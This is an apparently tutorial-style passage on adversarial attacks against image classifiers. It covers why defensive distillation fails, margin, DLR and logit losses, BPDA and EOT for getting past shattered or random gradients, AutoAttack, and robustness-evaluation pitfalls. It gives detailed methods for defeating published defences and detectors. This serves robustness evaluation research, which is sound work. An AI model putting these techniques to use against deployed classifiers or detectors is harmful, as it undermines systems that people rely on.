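During training, the second network's logits are divided by T, so it learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual, and these are no longer divided when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At that scale, softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities usually round to zero.

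In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at T = 30. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterated version failed against it, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. Katzir and Elovici had expected no difference, because with only two classes, leaving one means entering the other. The difference arises because distillation pushes pₛ toward 1. The factor 1 − pₛ in the untargeted gradient then approaches 0, which leaves that attack almost no gradient to follow, while the factor 1 − pₜ in the targeted gradient approaches 1, its maximum.

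A single network trained at a high temperature and then used at T = 1 matched full distillation in both accuracy and resistance to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The protection therefore seems to come from the size of the logits, with the first network's probabilities adding little.

One early targeted attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), failed against distillation. On MNIST its success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. As Katzir and Elovici describe it, JSMA changes two pixels at a time, one to lower the source class's probability and one to raise the target's. The search for the first pixel depends on the gradient that distillation removes, so the attack finds no suitable pair and stops. Carlini and Wagner found that a version of JSMA that uses logits also fails, but because it weights all changes in the logits equally. It rejects a pixel that raises the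 target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the logit of a class that is very unlikely to be predicted by 15. Larger logits make such rejections more common.

Carlini and Wagner also report that the original targeted attack, L-BFGS with cross-entropy, fails on distilled networks, which seems to contradict Katzir and Elovici. The results probably differ because of the order of the arithmetic. If a program computes softmax first, it gets a target probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero has no usable derivative, whereas computing the gradient directly as pₜ − 1 gives −1. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by T before applying softmax. The same division did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

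Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded every time, computes its loss from the logits instead of the softmax output. Defensive distillation only modestly increased the perturbation the attack needed. For random targets, the average L2 norm rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the distillation temperature made older attacks fail more often, but the correlation between temperature and perturbation size was only −0.05 across temperatures from 1 to 100.

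Pintor and colleagues later used distillation to test their method for diagnosing failed attacks. Their results on 100 test images also include AutoPGD, a version of PGD from Croce and Hein that adjusts its own step size:

| Attack on the distilled network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 0.95 |
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 0.99 |
| AutoPGD with a loss computed from logits | 0.00 |
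| Original attack, changed to use logits | 0.01 |

Improving the loss was enough to make the attack succeed, even with the old search. A better search with the old loss achieved nothing. Both failed evaluations showed two warning signs. The gradient was zero or impossible to compute, and the attack failed on all ten images tested even with no limit on how much it could change them. Without that limit, the attack is allowed to turn an image into any other, including ones the classifier labels differently, so the fault must lie in the attack.

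Katzir and Elovici draw a much broader conclusion, that nobody can block targeted attacks without also making a network impossible to train. Their argument is that a targeted attack treats the wrong label as if it were the right one, and so uses the same strong gradient that training uses to correct a mistake. The derivation supports only part of this. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

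∇ₓL = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ

They show that the first factor stays large for the target. The second factor depends on the rest of the network, and a defence can spoil it after training, for instance by adding a component with no useful derivative. Their claim that distillation fully protects against untargeted attacks similarly applies only to attacks that use cross-entropy. An untargeted attacker can switch to another loss or run a targeted attack towards each wrong class.

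### The margin loss and its confidence parameter

The loss with which Carlini and Wagner broke distillation is

L = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

The inner part is the negative of the margin, so its gradient is −1 for the target's logit, +1 for the strongest rival's and 0 for all others, however confident the classifier is. The loss stops falling once the margin reaches κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, this happens when the target's logit equals the strongest rival's, which suits an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation. With a larger κ, the loss falls until the target leads by that amount, which helps the image keep the target label after rounding or on a different network.

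κ is measured in logits, so the same value can be demanding for one network and trivial for another. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) used an untargeted form of the loss against a network that rates how clearly an object shows up in a CT scan. Raising κ from 0 to about 0.5 had almost no effect on the success rate. They conclude that the attack was already overshooting the boundary by more than that, so the requirement changed nothing. An attacker should look at the margins an attack reaches with κ = 0 before choosing a larger value.

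The loss also includes only one rival at a time. If pushing the dog down leaves the fox as the highest rival, the next gradient step pushes down only the fox and may undo some of the progress against the dog. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that attacks with this loss converged slowly when the image had to fool a second network. Raising κ helped up to a point and then made the results worse. They suspect that suppressing rivals interferes with raising the target's logit.

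### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The margin loss avoids softmax, but multiplying the logits by a constant still multiplies the loss. Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough scale could cause numerical trouble here too. Their alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, divides one difference between logits by another. For an untargeted attack on source class s, it is

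DLR = −(zₛ − max over i ≠ s of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, z₍₃₎ the third largest, and so on. The attacker maximises it. Adding a constant to every logit cancels out in both differences, and multiplying by a constant cancels out in the ratio. The value lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive when another class wins. The targeted form is

Targeted DLR = −(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

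The targeted loss needs at least four classes. If we add "coffee mug" to the dog photograph's classes with a logit of 0, the loss is −7/7.5, or about −0.93. It would be the same if distillation made every logit 100 times larger.

Croce and Hein compared the untargeted losses on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With AutoPGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. The margin loss was nearly as effective as DLR on average, but on individual networks it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher and never more than 5 points lower. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained against L2 attacks.

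The numerator of the targeted form compares the target only with the source class, so the loss can be positive even when a third class has the highest logit. Suppose an attack meant to change "dog" to "teapot" reaches logits of 5 for dog, 6 for fox, 5.5 for teapot and 0 for coffee mug. The loss is about 0.14, which is positive because teapot's logit is higher than dog's, but the classifier's label is "fox". This doesn't matter in AutoAttack, which uses the loss against nine target classes in turn and counts any wrong label as a success. An attacker who needs "teapot" should use the full margin or at least check it.

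The denominator in DLR can also make an attack fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that adds a class for rejected images and gives nearly equal, low scores to anything far from its training data. Nearly equal scores make the denominator almost zero, and the loss saturates. Robust accuracy was 20% under AutoPGD with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy had failed on the distilled network, so running both losses covers both cases, though it takes twice the computation.

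### After the target has won

An attacker who only needs to fool the network at hand can stop once the margin is positive. But an attacker who wants a large margin, usually so that the image also fools other networks, has to reach the margins in the lower rows of the two-class table, where the targeted gradient vanishes.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, noticed the problem in attacks with momentum, which add each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones. As the target's probability grew, successive perturbations became almost identical, an effect they call "noise curing". The usual momentum method rescales every gradient to the same length before adding it, so late and uninformative gradients count as much as early ones. Li and colleagues wanted a loss whose gradient grows as the image approaches the target class. They took the distance used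 in the Poincaré ball, a curved space inside a unit sphere in which distances become infinite at the edge:

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The point v represents the target class, with a value of 0.9999 for that class and 0 for every other. Using 1 instead of 0.9999 would make every distance to v infinite.

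They added a second term, a triplet loss, to move the image away from its source class:

[ D(z, t) − D(z, s) + γ ]₊, where D(z, c) = 1 − |z_c| / ‖z‖₂

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, and γ is the margin by which the logits must be closer to the target than to the source. For the unmodified dog photograph, D is 0.90 for the teapot and 0.20 for the dog. At (3, 4, 9), D is 0.13 for the teapot and 0.71 for the dog, so the triplet term is zero unless γ is above 0.58.

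Zhao and colleagues argue that the combined loss's growing gradient makes the attack overshoot. They also found that the loss barely changed over a run and oscillated slightly. It may change so little because the Poincaré distance depends mostly on how close v is to the edge. For the three-class photograph, the distance to "teapot" is 10.8 at the start and still 9.2 after the teapot has won by 5. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several dissimilar networks at once, attacks using the combined loss transferred worse than those using cross-entropy.

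Their own proposal is the simplest of all, the plain logit loss:

L = −zₜ

The logit loss has a gradient of −1 for the target's logit and 0 for every other logit throughout the attack. In experiments comparing the two losses, the cross-entropy loss soon came close to zero, while the logit loss kept falling and the target's logit kept rising. The perturbations were also tested on the same network used to compute them. For each target class, one perturbation was computed from a uniform grey image with a budget of 16/255, then added to 1,000 photographs. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, perturbations made with cross-entropy produced the target label 20.1% of the time on a VGG-16 network and 9.2% on ResNet-50. With the logit loss, the rates were 65.9% and 22.8%.

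The disadvantage is that the loss doesn't depend on the logits of other classes. If every logit rises by 5, the loss falls by 5, but the probabilities and the label stay the same. An attack could therefore keep lowering the loss without ever reaching the target label.

### Why the margin stops growing

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how each loss changes the logits over many attack steps. They attacked 50 images on ResNet-50 and tracked the three highest logits, along with the target's average lead over the 20 strongest other classes. With cross-entropy, the logits and the lead rose quickly in the first few steps. The lead then levelled off at around 10, and the logits began to fall at the same rate. With the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss, the lead levelled off slightly later. The plain logit loss kept increasing the target's logit and its lead, but it also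 raised the logits of other classes considerably.

Their remedy is to keep cross-entropy but shrink the logits by dividing them by a constant T before softmax. T is the same temperature used in distillation, but here it helps the attacker. The margin between logits now has to be T times larger before the gradient fades to the same extent. At a two-class margin of 20, the ordinary gradient is 0.000000002. With T = 5 it is 0.0036, including the extra factor of 1/5 from the division.

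The best T varies between networks. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, values of 5 or 10 gave images that transferred better than those from the logit loss, but VGG-16 needed a larger value. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the top two. Once the target leads, its scaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and the gradient cannot vanish. An attacker should treat the gap as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the scaled lead is itself constant and contributes nothing to the gradient.

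A third version drops cross-entropy and minimises the angle between the last layer's activations and the target class's weights. It did well on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 but failed on VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues do not determine why.

The pushes on the three logits of the dog photograph show how these losses differ, first for the unmodified image and then after the teapot has won:

| Loss | Push at (8, 6, 1): dog, fox, teapot | Push at (3, 4, 9): dog, fox, teapot |
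|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.88, −0.12, +1.00 | −0.002, −0.007, +0.009 |
| Cross-entropy with T = 5 | −0.10, −0.07, +0.17 | −0.04, −0.04, +0.08 |
| Margin loss, κ = 0 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Margin loss, κ = 10 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, −1, +1 |
| Plain logit loss | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, +1 |

Weng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the vanishing gradient. But their attack uses only the sign of each step, so the gradient's length cannot be the whole explanation, and its direction probably matters too. At logits (3, 4, 9), ordinary cross-entropy pushes the fox logit down 2.7 times as hard as the dog logit. Raising the temperature to T = 5 reduces this to 1.2 times. Among 1,000 classes, the ordinary loss concentrates on the few strongest rivals, while a higher temperature spreads the push over many.

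When the temperature T is very high, every class has nearly the same probability. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to the last layer's activations then approaches −wₜ/T, where wₜ is the target class's weights, provided that the weights of all classes roughly cancel out. The logit loss has the gradient −wₜ, which points the same way. In their measurements, the logits followed almost the same course with T at 50 or 100 as with the logit loss. The logit loss is therefore the high-temperature limit of cross-entropy. At a moderate temperature, cross-entropy still penalizes high logits for rival classes to some extent, which the logit loss does not.

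### Losses since 2024

Later work has mostly refined this scaling. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature Mixing* (2024), from the same group as Weng, uses a Gaussian-based normalisation of the logits to avoid having to choose a scaling method for each new network. It reports higher targeted success rates than the plain logit loss. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients among the particular difficulties of targeted attacks.

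In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) use margin-scaled cross-entropy as their standard loss and run it for 900 steps, but they doubt that the loss is the main obstacle to fooling an unfamiliar network. In their tests, specialised losses failed unless the attack also applied random transformations to the image, such as resizing, before each gradient. Without these transformations, the attacked network soon assigned almost full confidence to the target label. The transformations reduced that confidence, so they relieve the same saturation that the newer losses were designed to prevent. They also compared many transformations and found that gradient size was only weakly linked to success on other networks. A larger gradient keeps the attack changing the image, but the changes don't necessarily help it fool those networks.

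## Failures of the search for an adversarial image

Even when the loss has a strong gradient, PGD can miss an adversarial image within the budget. Pintor and colleagues describe six ways this happens. Two come from models whose gradients are missing or too noisy to follow, and four from the way the attack runs. For each failure they give a remedy and an indicator, an automatic check for that failure. They tested the indicators on published defences, most of which other researchers had already broken, and attacked 100 images per model.

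### Shattered gradients

Backpropagation needs a derivative from every component of the model. If a defence rounds each pixel value to one of ten levels, the rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and no derivative at the jumps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call missing or incorrect gradients like these "shattered". Numerical problems can also shatter gradients, as they do in networks trained with defensive distillation. The indicator computes the gradient for ten images and raises a flag if any gradient is zero or the program returns an error.

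The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes the image x through a preprocessing step g, such as JPEG compression, and then through a classifier f. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Compute f(g(x)) with the real g, so that the logits and the loss are those of the complete defence.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of f, at the point g(x).
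3. Pass this gradient back to the pixels of x unchanged, as if g had simply returned its input.
4. Take the usual PGD step and project.

The third step is reasonable because preprocessing that keeps the picture recognisable returns something close to its input. If a component changes its input a lot, the attacker looks for a smooth function that approximates the component and uses that function's derivative. The approximation belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

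Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. In the original evaluation, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. An attack that replaced the jump at each threshold with a ramp in the backward pass reduced this to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that this version had trained against a weaker attack and had not learned to resist theirs.

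A defence that cleans the image with a long optimisation loop causes a related problem. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the loop's steps, and the product can become extremely small or extremely large. To avoid this, the attacker can search only among images that the loop should leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, for example, moves each image towards the outputs of a generative model, so the attacker looks for an output of that model that resembles the source image but gets a wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such outputs for handwritten digits, but the real loop is imperfect and altered them enough to undo the attack. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

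### Random and noisy gradients

Some defences resize the image at random or switch off randomly chosen neurons. Following the gradient for one random draw leads towards an image that fools the model on that draw but may not fool it on the next. A model with no randomness can also make gradients unreliable if its loss jumps between neighbouring images. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change in the image can change which outputs are kept.

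Pintor and colleagues detect this by sampling 100 points within about 0.001 of the image and measuring by what percentage the loss at each point differs from the loss at the image itself. They treat an average difference of 10% or more as a sign of the problem. The average was 2% for an undefended network, 0.06% for an adversarially trained one, 41% for k-winners-take-all, and the maximum of 100% for a defence that transforms its input at random.

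The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), changes the attacker's problem to

minimise E_r[ L(x + δ, t; r) ] over δ, within the same budget

where r stands for the model's random choices and E_r for the average over them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step goes as follows:

1. Draw several random settings of the model.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image under each setting.
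3. Average the gradients and take a PGD step along the result.
4. Draw new settings for the next step.

When a model is noisy but deterministic, the attacker averages over copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 such copies against k-winners-take-all.

An attack on a randomized defence can overfit if it reuses the same few random settings. One defence randomly rescaled and padded ImageNet photographs, and its inventors tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of rescaling and padding patterns. Accuracy stayed at 32.8%, and they called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also reached the randomly chosen target class for every image, even when they required success on ten tries out of ten. Ten samples per step were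 enough to reduce the accuracy of another defence, which randomly drops neurons, to 0% on CIFAR-10.

More recently, evaluators have misjudged defences because they sampled the defences' randomness too few times. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step. These defences seemed robust until attackers computed their gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

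### Successes that the attack throws away

PGD can enter the target class's region at step 30 and leave it by step 50. If the program returns only the last image, it reports a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). Their indicator flags runs in which the final image fails but an earlier one succeeded. The remedy is to keep the best image found so far.

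The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all did not keep the best image the search had found, and this error affected 23% of the images. Keeping the best image would have reduced robust accuracy from 0.67 to about 0.44 without any change to the search. With a randomised defence, an attacker should test a stored image several times, because a single success may have been luck.

AutoAttack has a version of the same fault. When it finds no adversarial image, it returns the original image. This doesn't affect robust accuracy measured on the attacked network, but it distorts a transfer test, because an image that narrowly fails on the surrogate may still fool the victim.

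### Stopping too soon

A run with too few steps, or steps that are too small, can end while the loss is still falling. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues record the lowest loss so far at each step, then calculate what share of its total fall came in the last ten steps. They treat a share of 1% or more as a sign that the run stopped too early. If the lowest loss fell from 6 to 1 over the whole run and by 0.3 in the last ten steps, the share is 6%, so the attacker should use more steps or larger ones.

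Ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to make different errors, passed its original evaluation because the attack took only ten steps of size 0.003. The indicator checks whether the loss fell during the last ten steps, which here were the whole attack, so it was bound to flag it. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.

### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who cannot differentiate through part of a defence may leave that part out, run PGD on what remains and try the resulting images on the complete defence. This is a transfer attack, with the reduced model standing in for the real one. The indicator raises a flag when an image fools the reduced model but not the complete defence.

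The original evaluation of one JPEG-based defence attacked the network without the compression step, using DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Such a perturbation barely crosses the decision boundary, so a slight change to the image can restore the original label. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this evaluation with an additional defensive layer on the network, 78% of the images fooled the simplified network used in the attack but not the full defence. They then used BPDA to include the missing parts in the attack and replaced DeepFool with PGD, which kept increasing the network's confidence in the wrong label.

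The same failure affects detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of classifying them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can seem effective against attacks on the classifier alone and then fail once the attacker includes its score in the loss. If the detector rejects any image whose score s exceeds a threshold τ, one suitable loss is

L(x + δ, t) + λ · max( s(x + δ) − τ, 0 )

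where λ sets how much weight evasion gets. The second term is zero whenever the image passes the detector, so the attack can then concentrate on the target class. Designing a loss like this requires an understanding of the particular defence, and Pintor and colleagues do not expect it to be easy to automate.

### Bad local minima

The search can also get stuck where the loss is flat or where every small step makes the loss worse, even though better images exist elsewhere. Running the attack again with no limit on the perturbation can reveal this problem, because any failure must then come from the search. The same test exposed the failed attacks on distillation. The remedy is to change the loss, or how the attack uses its gradient, so that the search avoids getting stuck.

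Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious images, and the original attack on it sometimes got stuck in that class. Pintor and colleagues used more steps and a loss that did not steer the image into it. Another defence, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", detects attacks by measuring how the classifier's decision changes around an image. Its inventors had attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradients were so small that the image hardly changed. Restoring the sign and doubling the number of steps to 100 solved the problem.

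Removing the budget does not help if the attack's steps add up to less than the budget. In the original ensemble diversity attack, ten steps of 0.003 could change a pixel by at most 0.03, less than the budget of 0.031. The version without the budget failed on three of ten images, and taking more steps fixed this. An attacker should check that the step size times the number of steps exceeds the full range of pixel values before concluding that a local minimum caused the failure.

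### Robust accuracy after the repairs

Pintor and colleagues compared the original attacks with their repaired versions and with AutoPGD, which sets its step sizes automatically. They ran AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss and with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. For the JPEG defence, the first three columns show attacks on the stand-in.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
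|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Random input transformations | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Deep neural rejection | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Automatic step sizes were enough to break the ensemble diversity defence, but they did not fix the noisy gradients of k-winners-take-all or the missing compression step. The two losses gave very different results for the defences with detectors, so a single automatic attack could have made those defences look either almost completely ineffective or strongly robust, depending on the loss it used.

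With only 100 images, the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 for deep neural rejection is a single image and means nothing. The repaired result for k-winners-take-all is probably still too high, because two of the indicators still raised flags. To check for false alarms, the study included an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0.00 and 0.48. The indicators flagged neither.

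### Unlimited attacks on respected robust models

Pintor and colleagues next attacked six published robust classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images tested for one network, from Stutz and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 0.90 within the ordinary budget. It failed on two to five of the ten images for each of the other five networks, whose robust accuracies were between 0.47 and 0.65. Because an unlimited attack can reach images of every class, Pintor and colleagues conclude from these failures that all six evaluations are unreliable.

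These runs were almost certainly untargeted, because Pintor and colleagues report no target classes for them and the two attacks have the names of AutoPGD's untargeted versions. An untargeted search only has to leave the source class's region, which makes its failure more surprising. The result does not show whether a targeted search would also have got stuck. When the classifier is confident, cross-entropy has a much stronger gradient at the start of a targeted attack than at the start of an untargeted one, so aiming at a class might free some of the searches.

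The failure of an unlimited attack also does not show how far the measured robust accuracy is from the true value. In their own tests on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Croce and Hein used four methods to attack Carmon and colleagues' network, one of the six. Robust accuracy was between 59.5% and 66.6% under each method alone and 59.5% under all four combined. Two gradient-based attacks with different aims gave results within a percentage point of each other, and the attack without gradients was less successful than both. This makes a large hidden weakness in that network less likely, but cannot rule one out. For the Stutz network, which resisted every unlimited attack, the figure of 0.90 deserves little trust.

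The adversarially trained network that raised no flags was attacked with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps of 0.03, enough to cross the whole range of pixel values three times. So adversarial training doesn't necessarily make an unlimited search get stuck. The failures may depend on the particular networks or on how AutoPGD behaved without a budget.

### Signs of gradient masking

The indicators look inside a single attack. Athalye and colleagues compare different attacks instead, and list five signs that a model's gradients are masked:

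- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A larger budget does not produce more successes.

One sign that the search has failed is that an attack with less information or less freedom does at least as well as one that should be stronger. This happened with a defense that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Images computed on another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original evaluation, which had full access to the network, left it at 80%.

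Nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

### AutoAttack and its step-size rule

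Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each defence. It is built on AutoPGD, in which the user sets only the number of steps. The rules are the same for every model:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which can carry a pixel across its whole allowed range in one move.
2. At each step, combine three quarters of the new move with one quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly.
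3. Review progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come at about steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged.
5. After halving, return to the best image found so far and continue from there.

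AutoPGD uses large steps to explore the allowed region, then smaller ones to refine the best result. It decides whether to reduce the step size at checkpoints set as fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also explores for longer. The longer run's loss improves more slowly at first than a shorter run's but ends at a better value. Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with 1,000-step PGD at seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained networks. Fixed-step PGD levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and AutoPGD reached a better loss than PGD did with any fixed step size.

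AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- **AutoPGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong label.
- **AutoPGD with the targeted DLR loss** tries nine target classes in turn.
- **FAB** also tries nine target classes, but looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each one.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

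AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 classifiers that don't use randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

Several kinds of attack are needed because each one fails badly on some networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, AutoPGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0%. On k-winners-take-all, FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images, and the two versions of AutoPGD left robust accuracy at 40% and 32%. Square Attack reduced it the most, to 20%, even though it doesn't use gradients, which is one sign of gradient masking. All four attacks together left 18.5%, while the original paper reported 52.4%. The attack that Pintor and colleagues repaired by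 hand later left 9%, though on only 100 images.

AutoAttack can find a weakness without revealing its cause. Its later versions print a warning when they detect randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench marks an evaluation as suspicious when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks.

### Masking that appears during training

Gradient masking can also arise by accident in a standard form of adversarial training. TRADES trains a network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give similar probabilities before and after an attack. Its loss is

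cross-entropy on the clean image + β · (difference between the clean and attacked probabilities)

where β sets the weight of the second term, which TRADES measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of them gave these results:

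| Training run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A researcher who chose between these networks with 10-step PGD would pick the second, which is about half as robust as the first. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 percentage points. With batches of 256 images, all 10 runs were unstable at β = 1, 7 of 10 at β = 3, and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made instability more common.

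The researchers suspect that the network learns to defeat the particular gradient attack used in training instead of becoming robust. In some unstable periods, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping the network classify them.

To find the moment when masking begins, they measured whether PGD had settled:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x, g⟩

Here x is the original image, xₖ the image after k steps, g the gradient of the loss at xₖ and ‖g‖₁ the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The last term multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds up the results. In an untargeted attack, which raises the loss, a pixel at the top of its allowed range with a positive gradient contributes zero, because it is already as far as the gradient would move it. If the gradient has turned negative, the pixel contributes 2ε times the size of its gradient,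 and the attack should now move it the other way. A high total suggests that the loss is too rugged for PGD to converge.

FOSC rose sharply when masking began, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. However, FOSC is zero whenever the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the flat loss of a distilled network.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues add random noise to the first ten batches of the next training epoch whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The noise causes larger updates to the network, which can move it out of the rugged region. In a set of unstable runs, this reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.3 points in regular runs.

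### What the path of an attack can show

Durgule ran untargeted PGD on 3,000 images of clothing for each of three small networks and recorded the loss at each step, the step at which the label first changed, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

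| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that a network's robustness cannot be judged from its loss curve, since the two networks' robust accuracy differs by about 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the networks are almost equally robust, so one would expect the curves to be similar. A fair test would compare the curves at 0.2.

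The study found the step of first failure more informative. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at 0.2 still labelled many images correctly after all 20. The study recorded paths only for images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so the share of these that never fail, multiplied by clean accuracy, approximates the robust accuracy of that single run. The step of first failure also shows when labels change. If many change only in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably succeed more often.

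The gradient directions are harder to interpret. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one. Li and colleagues treat low similarity between steps as a sign of masking, whereas Durgule takes it as evidence that a robust network can have unstable gradients. The study measured robustness only with 20-step PGD from three starting points. It did not use Square Attack or another method that needs no gradients, so masking could account for part of the more robust network's advantage.

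### How researchers evaluate robustness now

Most evaluations still report robust accuracy and attack success rate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines robust accuracy over the whole test set, and attack success rate over only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack changes 45 of those labels, the success rate is 50% and robust accuracy is 45%. The paper adds worst-case probes, called canaries, at training time and reports systematic weaknesses that the usual tests miss, even in defences with mathematical guarantees.

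Researchers now often start with AutoAttack and add further checks for masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that score an image by its similarity to each training image. They found these classifiers more robust than neural networks with ordinary training, and checked for masking with an attack that doesn't use gradients. This check is particularly relevant because deep neural rejection has a similar component, which produces the nearly equal scores that made the DLR loss saturate.

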